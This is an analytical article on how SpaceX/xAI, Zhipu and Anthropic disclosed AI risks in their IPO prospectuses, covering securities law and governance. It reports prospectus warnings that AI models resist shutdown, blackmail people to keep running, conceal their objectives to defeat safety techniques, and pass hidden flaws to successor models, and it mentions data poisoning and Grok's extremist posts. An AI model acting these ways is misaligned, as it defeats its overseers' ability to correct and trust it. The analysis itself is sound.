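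The prospectus is also general about how the models might fail. SpaceX warns that they may hallucinate, mislead or reflect bias, and that it may not find every fault in time. "AI deception" appears without explanation in a long list of hazards. The company mentions an allegation that Grok was open to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. It does not mention that Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025, or that xAI apologised and blamed faulty code that had made the bot echo extremist posts. That was probably the best-known case of Grok acting against its developer's wishes.

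SpaceX had prepared for complaints about such gaps. Its risk section opens by stating that past events appear "by way of example only" and that the company makes no representation about whether a risk has already occurred. The company also presents the whole section as beliefs and opinions, as some securities lawyers recommend.

SpaceX warns that laws such as New York's RAISE Act, California's law on frontier models and the European Union's AI Act could delay or halt new systems, or force it to withdraw Grok's looser modes. The first public version of the prospectus already named all three laws, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called the company's disclosures about Grok's legal risks "unvarnished". That description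 is fair, but SpaceX says far less about the physical dangers that prompted some of these laws.

### No warning of an AI catastrophe

The risk factors contain no warning that someone might use Grok to make a biological or chemical weapon, that an AI system might escape its developers' control, or that AI might threaten humanity. The phrase "loss of control" does appear, but it refers to spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere over populated land. SpaceX comes closest when it warns about the public's reaction to AI, saying that if people perceive AI as "significantly disruptive to society", governments might restrict or ban it, or unrest might follow.

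SpaceX does describe other disasters in the same section. It warns that a rocket accident could kill people, including members of the public, and that a cyberattack on its satellites could set off a chain of collisions that leaves whole orbits unusable for an extended period. No such chain of collisions has ever happened, so the lack of a precedent can't be why the company left out an AI catastrophe.

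SpaceX covers safety work just as unevenly in this section. For rockets, it refers to extensive safety protocols that protect its staff and the public, and concedes that they may fail. For AI, it says that it devotes significant resources to developing, testing and maintaining its technology, but doesn't state in the risk factors what xAI tests for or what result would stop a release.

xAI had thought about these dangers. In August 2025 it published a Risk Management Framework that covered both malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The California law that SpaceX lists as a compliance cost requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. These include a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by helping someone build such a weapon or by evading its developer's control. An investor who looked up the statute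 would learn more about the danger than one who read the risk factors.

This could matter in court. If criminals used Grok in a large cyberattack, SpaceX could point to its general warning about cyberattacks. After a biological attack, it would have to rely on the phrase about people's safety, which is weak support under a rule that requires companies to describe each risk adequately. After a loss of control over an AI system, it would have almost nothing to cite. Plaintiffs could use xAI's own framework to show that the company had identified the danger before the IPO. SpaceX's best defense would be that the danger was too remote to be material, and a court might accept it because nobody can prove a probability for such an event.

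### Musk on the danger of AI

Musk's public statements about AI have been far more alarming than SpaceX's prospectus. In 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%.

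On AI's commercial prospects, by contrast, SpaceX is more cautious in its prospectus than Musk is in public. The Star reports that Musk called building AI data centres in space "a no-brainer" in January 2026 and said in February that space-based AI was "obviously the only way to scale". SpaceX tells investors that nobody has operated such data centres, that it could not easily repair them in orbit, and that the project may never be commercially viable.

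The "bespeaks caution" doctrine encourages warnings like the one about space data centres. Fear of liability should also have led SpaceX to warn about catastrophe, since its chief executive had been doing so for over a decade. Its lawyers may have concluded that human extinction is not an investment risk because nobody would be left to sue, but anyone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction must also believe in a considerable chance of smaller disasters, after which shareholders could still sue.

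A buyer suing SpaceX could quote Musk's remarks as evidence that the danger was important enough to disclose. SpaceX could reply that his views were well known and already part of the total mix of information, and that he was speaking about AI in general, not about Grok.

### Musk's control

SpaceX's prospectus describes Musk's control of the company precisely. The public buys Class A shares with one vote each, while Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders elect 51% of the board, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Musk also holds a majority of all votes, so he can choose every director. SpaceX intends to use stock-exchange exemptions for controlled companies, and does not expect every member of its pay and nominations committee to be an independent director. Three days before SpaceX listed, the Council of Institutional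 Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, wrote to the company that Class A buyers would have "little or no voice" in its governance (CII, 2026).

For AI safety, Musk's judgement therefore matters more than any written rule. The SpaceX risk factors describe no body comparable to the foundation committee that can halt a release at OpenAI. Class A shareholders could not overrule Musk if he stopped training Grok because he thought it dangerous, or if he released a model they considered reckless. His pay gives him a reason to expand, because a block of about 302 million Class B shares vests only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centres beyond Earth with 100 terawatts of computing capacity a year. At the end of March, its AI data centres had a capacity of about 1 gigawatt, one hundred-thousandth of that.

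Shareholders who wanted a vote on AI safety would struggle to get one. A person or group proposing a resolution must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, 3% of the company is worth about $52 billion. SpaceX's bylaws also send securities claims against the company, its directors or its underwriters to a Texas business court. If another court refuses to transfer such a claim, the claim goes to arbitration. Anyone who buys the shares is deemed to have agreed to this, though SpaceX concedes that the law on such clauses is unsettled. The clauses would determine who hears the first claim that a prospectus covering a frontier lab was misleading, but would not change what counts as misleading.

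### What the SEC asked

The SEC released its correspondence with SpaceX on 13 July, a month after the listing. According to *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026), the first letter, dated 24 April, contained 56 comments, and three more rounds followed. *Post-mortem* cites a Deloitte sample of 50 recent IPOs in which the first letter averaged 22 comments and none had more than 45. Large and complicated companies have received more, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, with 55 comments in 2020, and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, with 86 in 2014.

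The AI questions that McKenna and Usvyatsky highlight are about SpaceX's business. SEC staff repeatedly asked why the company did not report monthly active users, and McKenna and Usvyatsky also discuss whether it should have broken down its AI results in more detail. Other staff comments led to changes in the passages on shareholders' rights, tax and the useful lives of equipment. Staff comments also led to changes in the risk factors. One of those comments may have been about dangerous uses of AI, but McKenna and Usvyatsky do not name misuse or loss of control among the topics.

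SpaceX wrote its warning about sexualised images without prompting from the SEC. Satter, Wang and Dastin quoted it from the confidential draft in a Reuters report, which The Star carried on the day SEC staff sent their first letter.

Investors who criticised the xAI disclosures also focused on money. SOC Investment Group, which represents union pension funds, was waiting for the letters to see whether the staff had asked about an impairment test, which checks whether an asset is still worth its value in the accounts. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports no similar interest in what xAI's models might do.

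### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu, a Beijing developer registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology, began trading on 8 January 2026. It sold 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion, or $6.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). It was the first IPO of a large-model developer anywhere, according to a Conventus Law notice about the law firm Linklaters' work on the deal. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, began trading a day later.

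Zhipu sold no shares in the United States, so Item 105 and Section 11 did not apply. Hong Kong law requires a prospectus to contain enough information for a reasonable person to form a valid and justifiable opinion of the shares and the company's finances. Zhipu listed under a chapter of the exchange's rules meant for young technology companies, and its prospectus warns near the front that shares in such companies carry high risks because the companies are hard to value.

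The main risks in Zhipu's prospectus are competition, reliance on other companies' computing power and changing Chinese regulation. The prospectus discusses six sets of Chinese AI rules, which cover content, data security and military use, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. Chinese law makes the provider of a public chatbot responsible for unlawful content that it generates, and requires a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion. Misuse is therefore partly a licensing risk for a Chinese developer's shareholders, because the state can take the service offline if a user gets forbidden material out of the model, even if no one was hurt.

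These rules are more definite for investors than the American ones because they identify who can stop the product and on what grounds. But they were not written mainly to prevent mass-casualty attacks, and a company could comply with every content rule and still release a model that helps a biologist make a pathogen more dangerous. Zhipu and MiniMax both publish the weights of many of their models, which makes such misuse harder to stop. Zhipu and xAI both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, promising to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models.

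Zhipu's most immediate danger was running out of money. In the first half of 2025 it lost about $325 million on revenue of about $26 million. Stockopedia says research costs and price wars were squeezing both Chinese companies, and that they went public unusually early because venture capital had become scarcer. For shareholders in a company like that, an AI catastrophe is one of several ways to lose everything, and probably not the most likely. SpaceX shareholders had more to lose, because the company's market value was about 260 times Zhipu's and it had a profitable satellite business that an AI disaster could damage.

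### How specific SpaceX and Zhipu were

| Company | Risk | How specific | Past events |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Sexualised images made with Grok | Names two product modes and two regulators | Investigations, class actions, lost markets (unnamed) |
| SpaceX | Other misuse, including cyberattacks | General, partly in Meta's words | States that misuse has happened, describes no case |
| SpaceX | Faults in the models | General list | An allegation of data poisoning; not the July 2025 posts |
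| SpaceX | AI regulation | Names three AI laws | Irish and US inquiries |
| SpaceX | Musk's control | Exact voting rights and thresholds | Brazil's freeze of Starlink's assets over X |
| SpaceX | Mass-casualty misuse, loss of control over AI | Absent from the risk factors | None |
| Zhipu | Chinese AI regulation | Six sets of rules | Not applicable before listing |
| Zhipu | Competition and the cost of computing | Figures for revenue and spending | Losses in every reported period since 2022 |

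## The Anthropic prospectus on misuse, loss of control and extinction

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that SpaceX left out. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), no company in modern history had gone to such extremes in its IPO risk factors.

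### From the confidential draft to the listing

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1. By late September investors and reporters had seen a version of the prospectus in which 80 of 261 pages dealt with risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That version already contained the phrase "existential risks to humanity". Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October. Mills puts the filing's 93-page risk section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as the one in Facebook's IPO filing.

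*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment in early November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November. The same day Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its proposed range, and trading began on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. If the shares became worthless and a court blamed the prospectus for the whole loss, buyers in the IPO could claim up to $81.3 billion under Section 11.

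### "To humanity" and "to society"

News reports quote Anthropic as warning of catastrophic or existential risks "to humanity" and "to society". The two phrases come from different sentences in the October filing.

The sentence about humanity appears in a discussion of systems that act with little human oversight. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and also attributes them to regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. The concern is that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could pose these risks, particularly if people misuse it, copy it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy.

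The prospectus warns that such systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks "to society if not developed and deployed responsibly", as quoted in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical Los Angeles Times column. According to NDTV Profit, the surrounding text warns that Anthropic regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, that it may fail to recognise abilities it should restrict, and that other developers may not take similar precautions.

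The November amendments kept the sentence about humanity. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quoted it in the same words the day after trading began. It is less clear whether the sentence about society also remained unchanged.

Anthropic reports the risk to humanity as a concern held by others and some of its own staff, but seems to state the risk to society in its own voice. The risk to society is also the weaker claim, since a society can collapse without everyone dying. In both sentences, the danger depends on somebody's carelessness. But Anthropic adds to the second that it works to reduce the risks and that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", so it does not claim that careful development would be enough.

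### Weapons, shutdown and successor models

Anthropic's most definite claim is about weapons. It says its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects future models to show these abilities too. The claim about current models describes something the company has already observed, so its test records could disprove it.

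Anthropic also calls its safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledges that people have got around them, ABC News reports. According to NDTV Profit, the company adds that its staff might inadvertently disable automated filters, and that it checks customers' identities more thoroughly through some sales channels than others. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company says criminals have already used AI in major cyberattacks and that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm". Risk sections rarely tell investors which of two dangers is worse.

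Anthropic gives three possible causes of loss of control: a model's aims may differ from what people intended, its developers may have specified its objective wrongly, or it may act to preserve itself. Any of these could lead it to do harm "independently and at scale without human intervention". Models might resist shutdown or blackmail someone to stay in operation. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* presents this only as a warning about future systems. Mills reports that Anthropic says AI models, including its own, have already behaved this way, and the passages Direct Message News quotes support her reading.

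The prospectus also describes the risks of using Claude to build Claude. Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". If a model with a hidden flaw helps to train its successor, the flaw may carry over, and Anthropic says such errors could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Human reviewers might miss them because the models may work faster than people can check. The models have also become better at defeating some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

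Investors should probably give that last admission more weight than the word "existential". A company's claims about product safety are only as reliable as its tests, and Anthropic tells shareholders that its tests may become less reliable as its products become more capable.

Anthropic can't easily avoid this danger, because its business plan depends on the same activity. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, reads the prospectus as saying that the core plan is for models to improve their successors, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Staff could slow the process to check each step more carefully, but by the company's own account it would then lose customers.

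Other developers' mistakes could also hurt Anthropic. A serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Boston 25 News. Constellation warns its shareholders about accidents at other companies' reactors for the same reason. But Constellation can look up those reactors' safety records, while Anthropic has only limited knowledge of what its rivals' models do when used internally.

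Anthropic also warns that it may not be able to buy enough insurance. After a catastrophe caused by AI, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The company would then have to pay from its own resources. It held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the IPO. An accident as costly as Deepwater Horizon, for which BP charged $40.9 billion against its 2010 accounts, would have used nearly a third of that. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so most of that cash already has another use.

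### How harm to the world becomes harm to the business

Anthropic repeatedly follows a danger to other people with its effect on the company.

| Danger | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Models develop faster than safety measures | Safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damaged reputation |
| Another developer's model causes serious harm | Public backlash and regulation of the whole industry |
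| A model seems to manipulate people | Scrutiny, lawsuits and lost reputation, whether or not anyone is hurt |
| An AI agent injures someone or releases a hazardous substance | Legal claims, even from customers who set up the agent themselves |
| Governments come to regard models as possibly sentient | New rules, public pressure and questions about "digital slavery" |

Seven weeks before the public filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The prediction was largely right, although Anthropic also kept the word "existential".

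Item 105 covers a danger to the public only through its effect on the company or its shares, which encourages drafters to restate public dangers as business risks. Drafters who follow the rule list very unequal harms side by side. When Anthropic writes that fast development could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", the first item might mean many deaths and the third might mean a month of bad press.

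The translation helps someone deciding whether to buy the shares, but the same rule makes the prospectus a poor guide for everyone else. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. A lab whose models misbehave may have to delay products, which can cost shareholders money even without a catastrophe.

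### Extinction as an investment risk

Extinction is a strange risk to disclose to investors because it would destroy the value of every asset at once. Suppose an Anthropic share and a supermarket share cost the same today. If all goes well, the Anthropic share will be worth $200 in ten years and the supermarket share $150. The table compares two dangers, each with a 30% chance of happening.

| | Anthropic share, on average | Supermarket share, on average | Better choice |
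|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster possible | $200 | $150 | Anthropic |
| 30% chance of a disaster that ruins only Anthropic | $140 | $150 | Supermarket |
| 30% chance of extinction | $140 | $105 | Anthropic |

The chance of extinction reduces the value of both investments by the same proportion, so even a 90% chance would give no reason to prefer the supermarket. Mowshowitz remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its stock and its bonds "perform identically", whereas in an ordinary bankruptcy bondholders are paid before shareholders.

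People who think extinction is likely might still save less and spend more, which would slightly lower the price of all shares. They might also prefer AI shares to others. If AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everybody, the companies that make it may first earn enormous profits, and a selfish investor who expected both the profits and the threat would want to own their shares in the meantime.

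Investors also have a moral reason not to buy the shares. Most of the money from the IPO goes to the company, so buyers help pay for the technology whose risks the prospectus describes. But someone who buys 100 shares contributes $8,300 to a sale of $81.3 billion, and almost all of any harm would fall on other people. An investor who cares only about returns has no reason to consider this objection.

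A disaster short of extinction would affect shareholders very differently. An attack that killed thousands of people and led governments to ban the most capable models would ruin Anthropic but not a supermarket company. The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" covers both a danger that should affect the share price and one that mostly should not. State of AI suggested that a warning of extinction might be either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error. For an investor choosing between shares, it is closer to a category error, but it still matters as evidence that smaller disasters are possible.

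### What insiders have said

Some of Anthropic's people have described the danger much more bluntly than the company did in its prospectus. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told *The Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios the situation could be out of control by the end of 2027.

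Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making models pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. According to State of AI, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade. He added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said that the risk from current models was low and that he worried about future systems able to improve themselves, but most headlines left this out.

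Nolan reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This estimate is a personal judgement about an unprecedented event, and other serious researchers give far lower figures, some close to zero.

Anthropic's sentence about humanity contains no number, and the press, which searched the prospectus for its most alarming passages, reported none elsewhere. The contrast with Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more serious, because a probability is an opinion about the future, while whether a company has a plan is a fact about the present. Anthropic's statement that it can give "no assurance" of success would be true whether the company had a good plan that might fail or no plan at all.

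### Whether the law required a probability

Item 105 doesn't require companies to estimate the probability of the risks they disclose, so Anthropic could leave such estimates out. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) includes a satirical set of risk factors in which a board-level "Calamity Calibration Committee" keeps assessing the odds. A real committee couldn't calibrate its estimates of human extinction risk against past cases, because there are none.

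A plaintiff could still argue that the warning was misleading without the estimates. The closest precedent is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Section 11 case about a pharmacy company that said it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, a company might be liable if it called its conduct lawful after its own lawyers had advised otherwise, but it would not have to disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues had none.

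Hubinger and Amodei are senior, and Amodei, the chief executive, signed the registration statement. Anthropic discloses that concerns exist "within our organization", but that phrase could also describe a few worried engineers. A plaintiff could argue that investors needed to know how senior the worried people were and how worried they were.

A claim based only on the missing number would probably fail, because Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates were public and widely reported before the IPO and so were already part of the total mix of information. Anthropic's lawyers could add that printing 10% or 25% in a prospectus would have made a guess look like a measurement. A claim based on the missing plan has a better chance, though it would also face the objection that Hubinger had publicly said the plan was missing.

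The estimates would still have been useful to investors because of what they imply about smaller disasters. A 10% chance over ten years is roughly 1% a year. If that were the chance of a disaster that wiped out the value of Anthropic's shares but not of other companies', an investor who would otherwise accept a 4% yield would pay roughly a fifth less for them. Investors need an estimate of the chance of that kind of disaster, but nobody has published one.

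### Whether the warning was understated or frank

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

He is right about the sentence on humanity. "Concerns have been raised" would be true even if only a handful of people had raised them, and it does not commit the company to a view. His claim that existential risk appears only in the passive voice is too strong, because the sentence on society is in the active voice and Anthropic does not seem to attribute it to anyone else.

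Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", and the AI warnings from Alphabet and SpaceX are much vaguer, which supports her view. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

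Some critics suspect that the frankness is good for business. The Associated Press noted that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A company that says its product is so capable that it could be dangerous is also advertising that capability. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, accused AI leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting of it to prospective investors as a "competitive advantage". Some people called Coxon's resignation a publicity stunt. State of AI doubted this, because no bank selling shares at such a valuation would want the alignment lead to announce that the company had no plan.

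The extinction sentence is a poor basis for deciding between the two views, since nearly any frontier lab could include it and almost nothing could prove it false. Anthropic took more legal risk when it wrote about weapons and its declining ability to measure alignment, because its internal records could contradict those statements. It was franker on those subjects than any other company whose warnings about AI are public, but more guarded about its leaders' beliefs on the worst outcome than the leaders themselves are.

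### What the demand for the shares shows

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, Direct Message News reports. The warning therefore did not deter enough buyers to spoil the sale, though the price does not measure how likely those buyers thought a catastrophe was.

A buyer could believe Hubinger's estimate and still want the shares, since other investments would do no better in an extinction. The draft had also leaked in September, and Amodei had been talking about the danger for years, so any effect of the risk on the price probably came before the prospectus. Many buyers will not have read the warning, as the risk factors take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. The first-day rise was ordinary, because US IPOs since 1980 have gained nearly a fifth on average on their first day, according to data from the finance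 professor Jay Ritter.

The price also did not have to reflect the views of people who feared the technology. They could choose not to buy, but betting against a newly listed company is difficult while few of its shares are available to borrow.

Anthropic's bonds are a slightly better gauge of ordinary disasters, because bondholders gain little if the company does very well and lose money if it fails. Rating agencies rate them BB+, one step below investment grade, and Mowshowitz puts the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5%. But a lender could demand that yield because of the $895.4 billion in spending commitments alone, without considering a pandemic or an escaped model.

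## The Anthropic prospectus on putting mission before profit

Anthropic told the people who bought its shares that it may sometimes choose to earn less than it could. Unlike its lenders, they have no contract that fixes what the company owes them.

### The Company Purpose and the founders' letter

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation defines the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls this its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times in the 318-page October filing, according to the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik. Anthropic also warns, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

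The word "responsible" is important, and people could apply it in opposite ways to the same model. Anthropic argues that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* calls a paradox. A director who believes this could defend releasing a model early as serving the Company Purpose, while a more cautious director could defend delaying it on the same ground.

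All seven founders signed a letter near the front of the prospectus. It groups the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). The founders also ask buyers not to see the purchase "in purely transactional terms". This request is milder than OpenAI's old advice to think of an investment as a donation, and it isn't legally binding, because shareholders owe the company nothing beyond the price of their shares.

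The founders' letter is part of the prospectus, so Section 11 covers it. Courts usually treat vague statements of good intentions as "puffery", which no reasonable investor would rely on, so the founders' hopes for humanity would rarely support a lawsuit. Their factual claims could, such as their statement that Anthropic already works with the US federal government in areas including cybersecurity and intelligence collection.

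Anthropic warns in its risk factors that its structure may lead to decisions that go against the company's financial interests, even in the long term, and reduce the value of the public's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. By including the long term, Anthropic concedes that some sacrifices may never pay off, whereas many companies tell shareholders that a sacrifice now will pay off later.

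But it does not promise to make them. Like any public benefit corporation, Anthropic only has to balance its purpose against the interests of shareholders and of people its conduct affects. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety and security. Delaware law lets Anthropic's directors put safety ahead of profit but seldom requires them to.

It also makes their choice hard to challenge. A director who has no personal conflict and has studied the question is protected unless no sensible person would have made the same decision. Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Shareholders of a listed one can sue over how its directors balance competing interests if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the IPO price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares.

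### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and three of them carry votes but no share of the profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
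| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

There is only one Class F share, and its voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% however many Class A shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

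The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body intended to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to choose most of the company's board. Anthropic set it up in 2023, the year OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that when worried investors asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but the board can, and the Trust now chooses most of its members.

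Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff who have pledged the most have the most say in that vote. The power to overrule the Trust protects the company from trustees who lose touch with it, but it also leaves the Trust weakest when founders and staff agree on something dangerous.

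Anthropic's first confidential draft left control with the Trust and did not include the founders' share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In September the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the new class of shares, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Private investors therefore had a vote on the arrangement, while IPO investors could only accept it or not buy shares.

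The Class F share lapses after the founders leave. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back for nothing. The two periods total about 18 months, though Hiltzik, writing about the October filing, put the wait at about three years. Class A holders would then elect three directors and the Trust would still elect four. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, once a common defense against hostile takeovers.

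The Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which gives it the same kind of exemption that SpaceX uses. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister. A separate safety and risk committee consists of two directors from outside the founding group: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

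### A vote on a profitable release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could bring in $10 billion a year, and the board holds it back after a worrying safety test. A pension fund proposes a resolution asking the board to release it. For simplicity, assume there are 1,000 votes: 499 held by Class A holders and 501 by Founder LLC. Four-fifths of the Class A votes, about 399, favour release.

| How the founders divide | Class F votes | Result |
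|---|---|---|
| 4–3 against release | 501 against | Fails, 399 to 601 |
| 4–3 for release | 501 for | Passes, 900 to 100 |
| Tied, after one has left | 401 for, 100 against | Passes, 800 to 200 |

In the first row, four people outvote a large majority of the other shareholders. The three founders who disagree with them can still vote their own Class A shares for release, but this doesn't change the outcome.

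Even if the resolution passed, the model might not be released. Under Delaware law the board runs the company, and a shareholder resolution of this kind is normally only a request. If the Trust's four directors opposed release and the other three supported it, the board would not release the model. Founder LLC could help replace the three directors who already agree with it, but not the four who don't. The founders would have to persuade one of the four or get the employees to help them overrule the Trust.

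Suppose instead that the founders want to hold the model back and the Trust's directors want to release it. The four directors can order the release, and the Class F votes cannot stop them. But the founders run the company day to day, and if the directors pushed them too hard, they might lose the founders and much of the staff, as OpenAI's board nearly did in 2023.

Public shareholders cannot decide the matter in either case. They can sell their shares or sue over how the directors balanced the company's interests, but a suit would probably fail.

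### What Google, Lemonade and Coursera told investors

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, began its 2004 prospectus with an "owner's manual" for shareholders. They promised to do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains", and argued that this would benefit Google in the long run. The founders and other insiders kept shares with ten votes each, and the founders told buyers that the votes they were getting would give them little influence on strategy. They also pledged about 1% of Google's equity and profits to charity.

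Hiltzik compares Anthropic's purpose to Google's motto, "Don't be evil", which he considers "largely wishful". In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Google of deceiving users about their privacy, and a year later Google paid a $22.5 million penalty over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. It settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. The motto did not restrain the company in these cases, though Google's managers did sometimes give up business for a principle. In 2010, partly because of a hacking attack, Google stopped censoring its search results in China, and it lost much of its position there. The founders' votes made it hard for angry shareholders to reverse that decision.

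Google was an ordinary corporation, but Lemonade and Coursera went public as public benefit corporations, in 2020 and 2021. Lemonade, an insurer that gives part of its unclaimed premiums to charity, warned investors that its focus on a public benefit might hurt its financial performance. Coursera, which provides online courses, warned that balancing several interests might lead it to act in ways that did not maximise shareholder value. Neither company gave a separate trust the power to appoint most of its directors, so shareholders who disliked how the board balanced these interests could try to vote it out.

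Much of Anthropic's warning is therefore familiar. Founder control through a class of shares with adjustable votes is not new either. Palantir, a data-analysis company, used such shares to give its three founders just under half the votes when it listed in 2020. Anthropic has combined this kind of warning with founder control and added a trust that picks most of the board. According to a CNBC report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic says its structure has no direct precedent among public companies.

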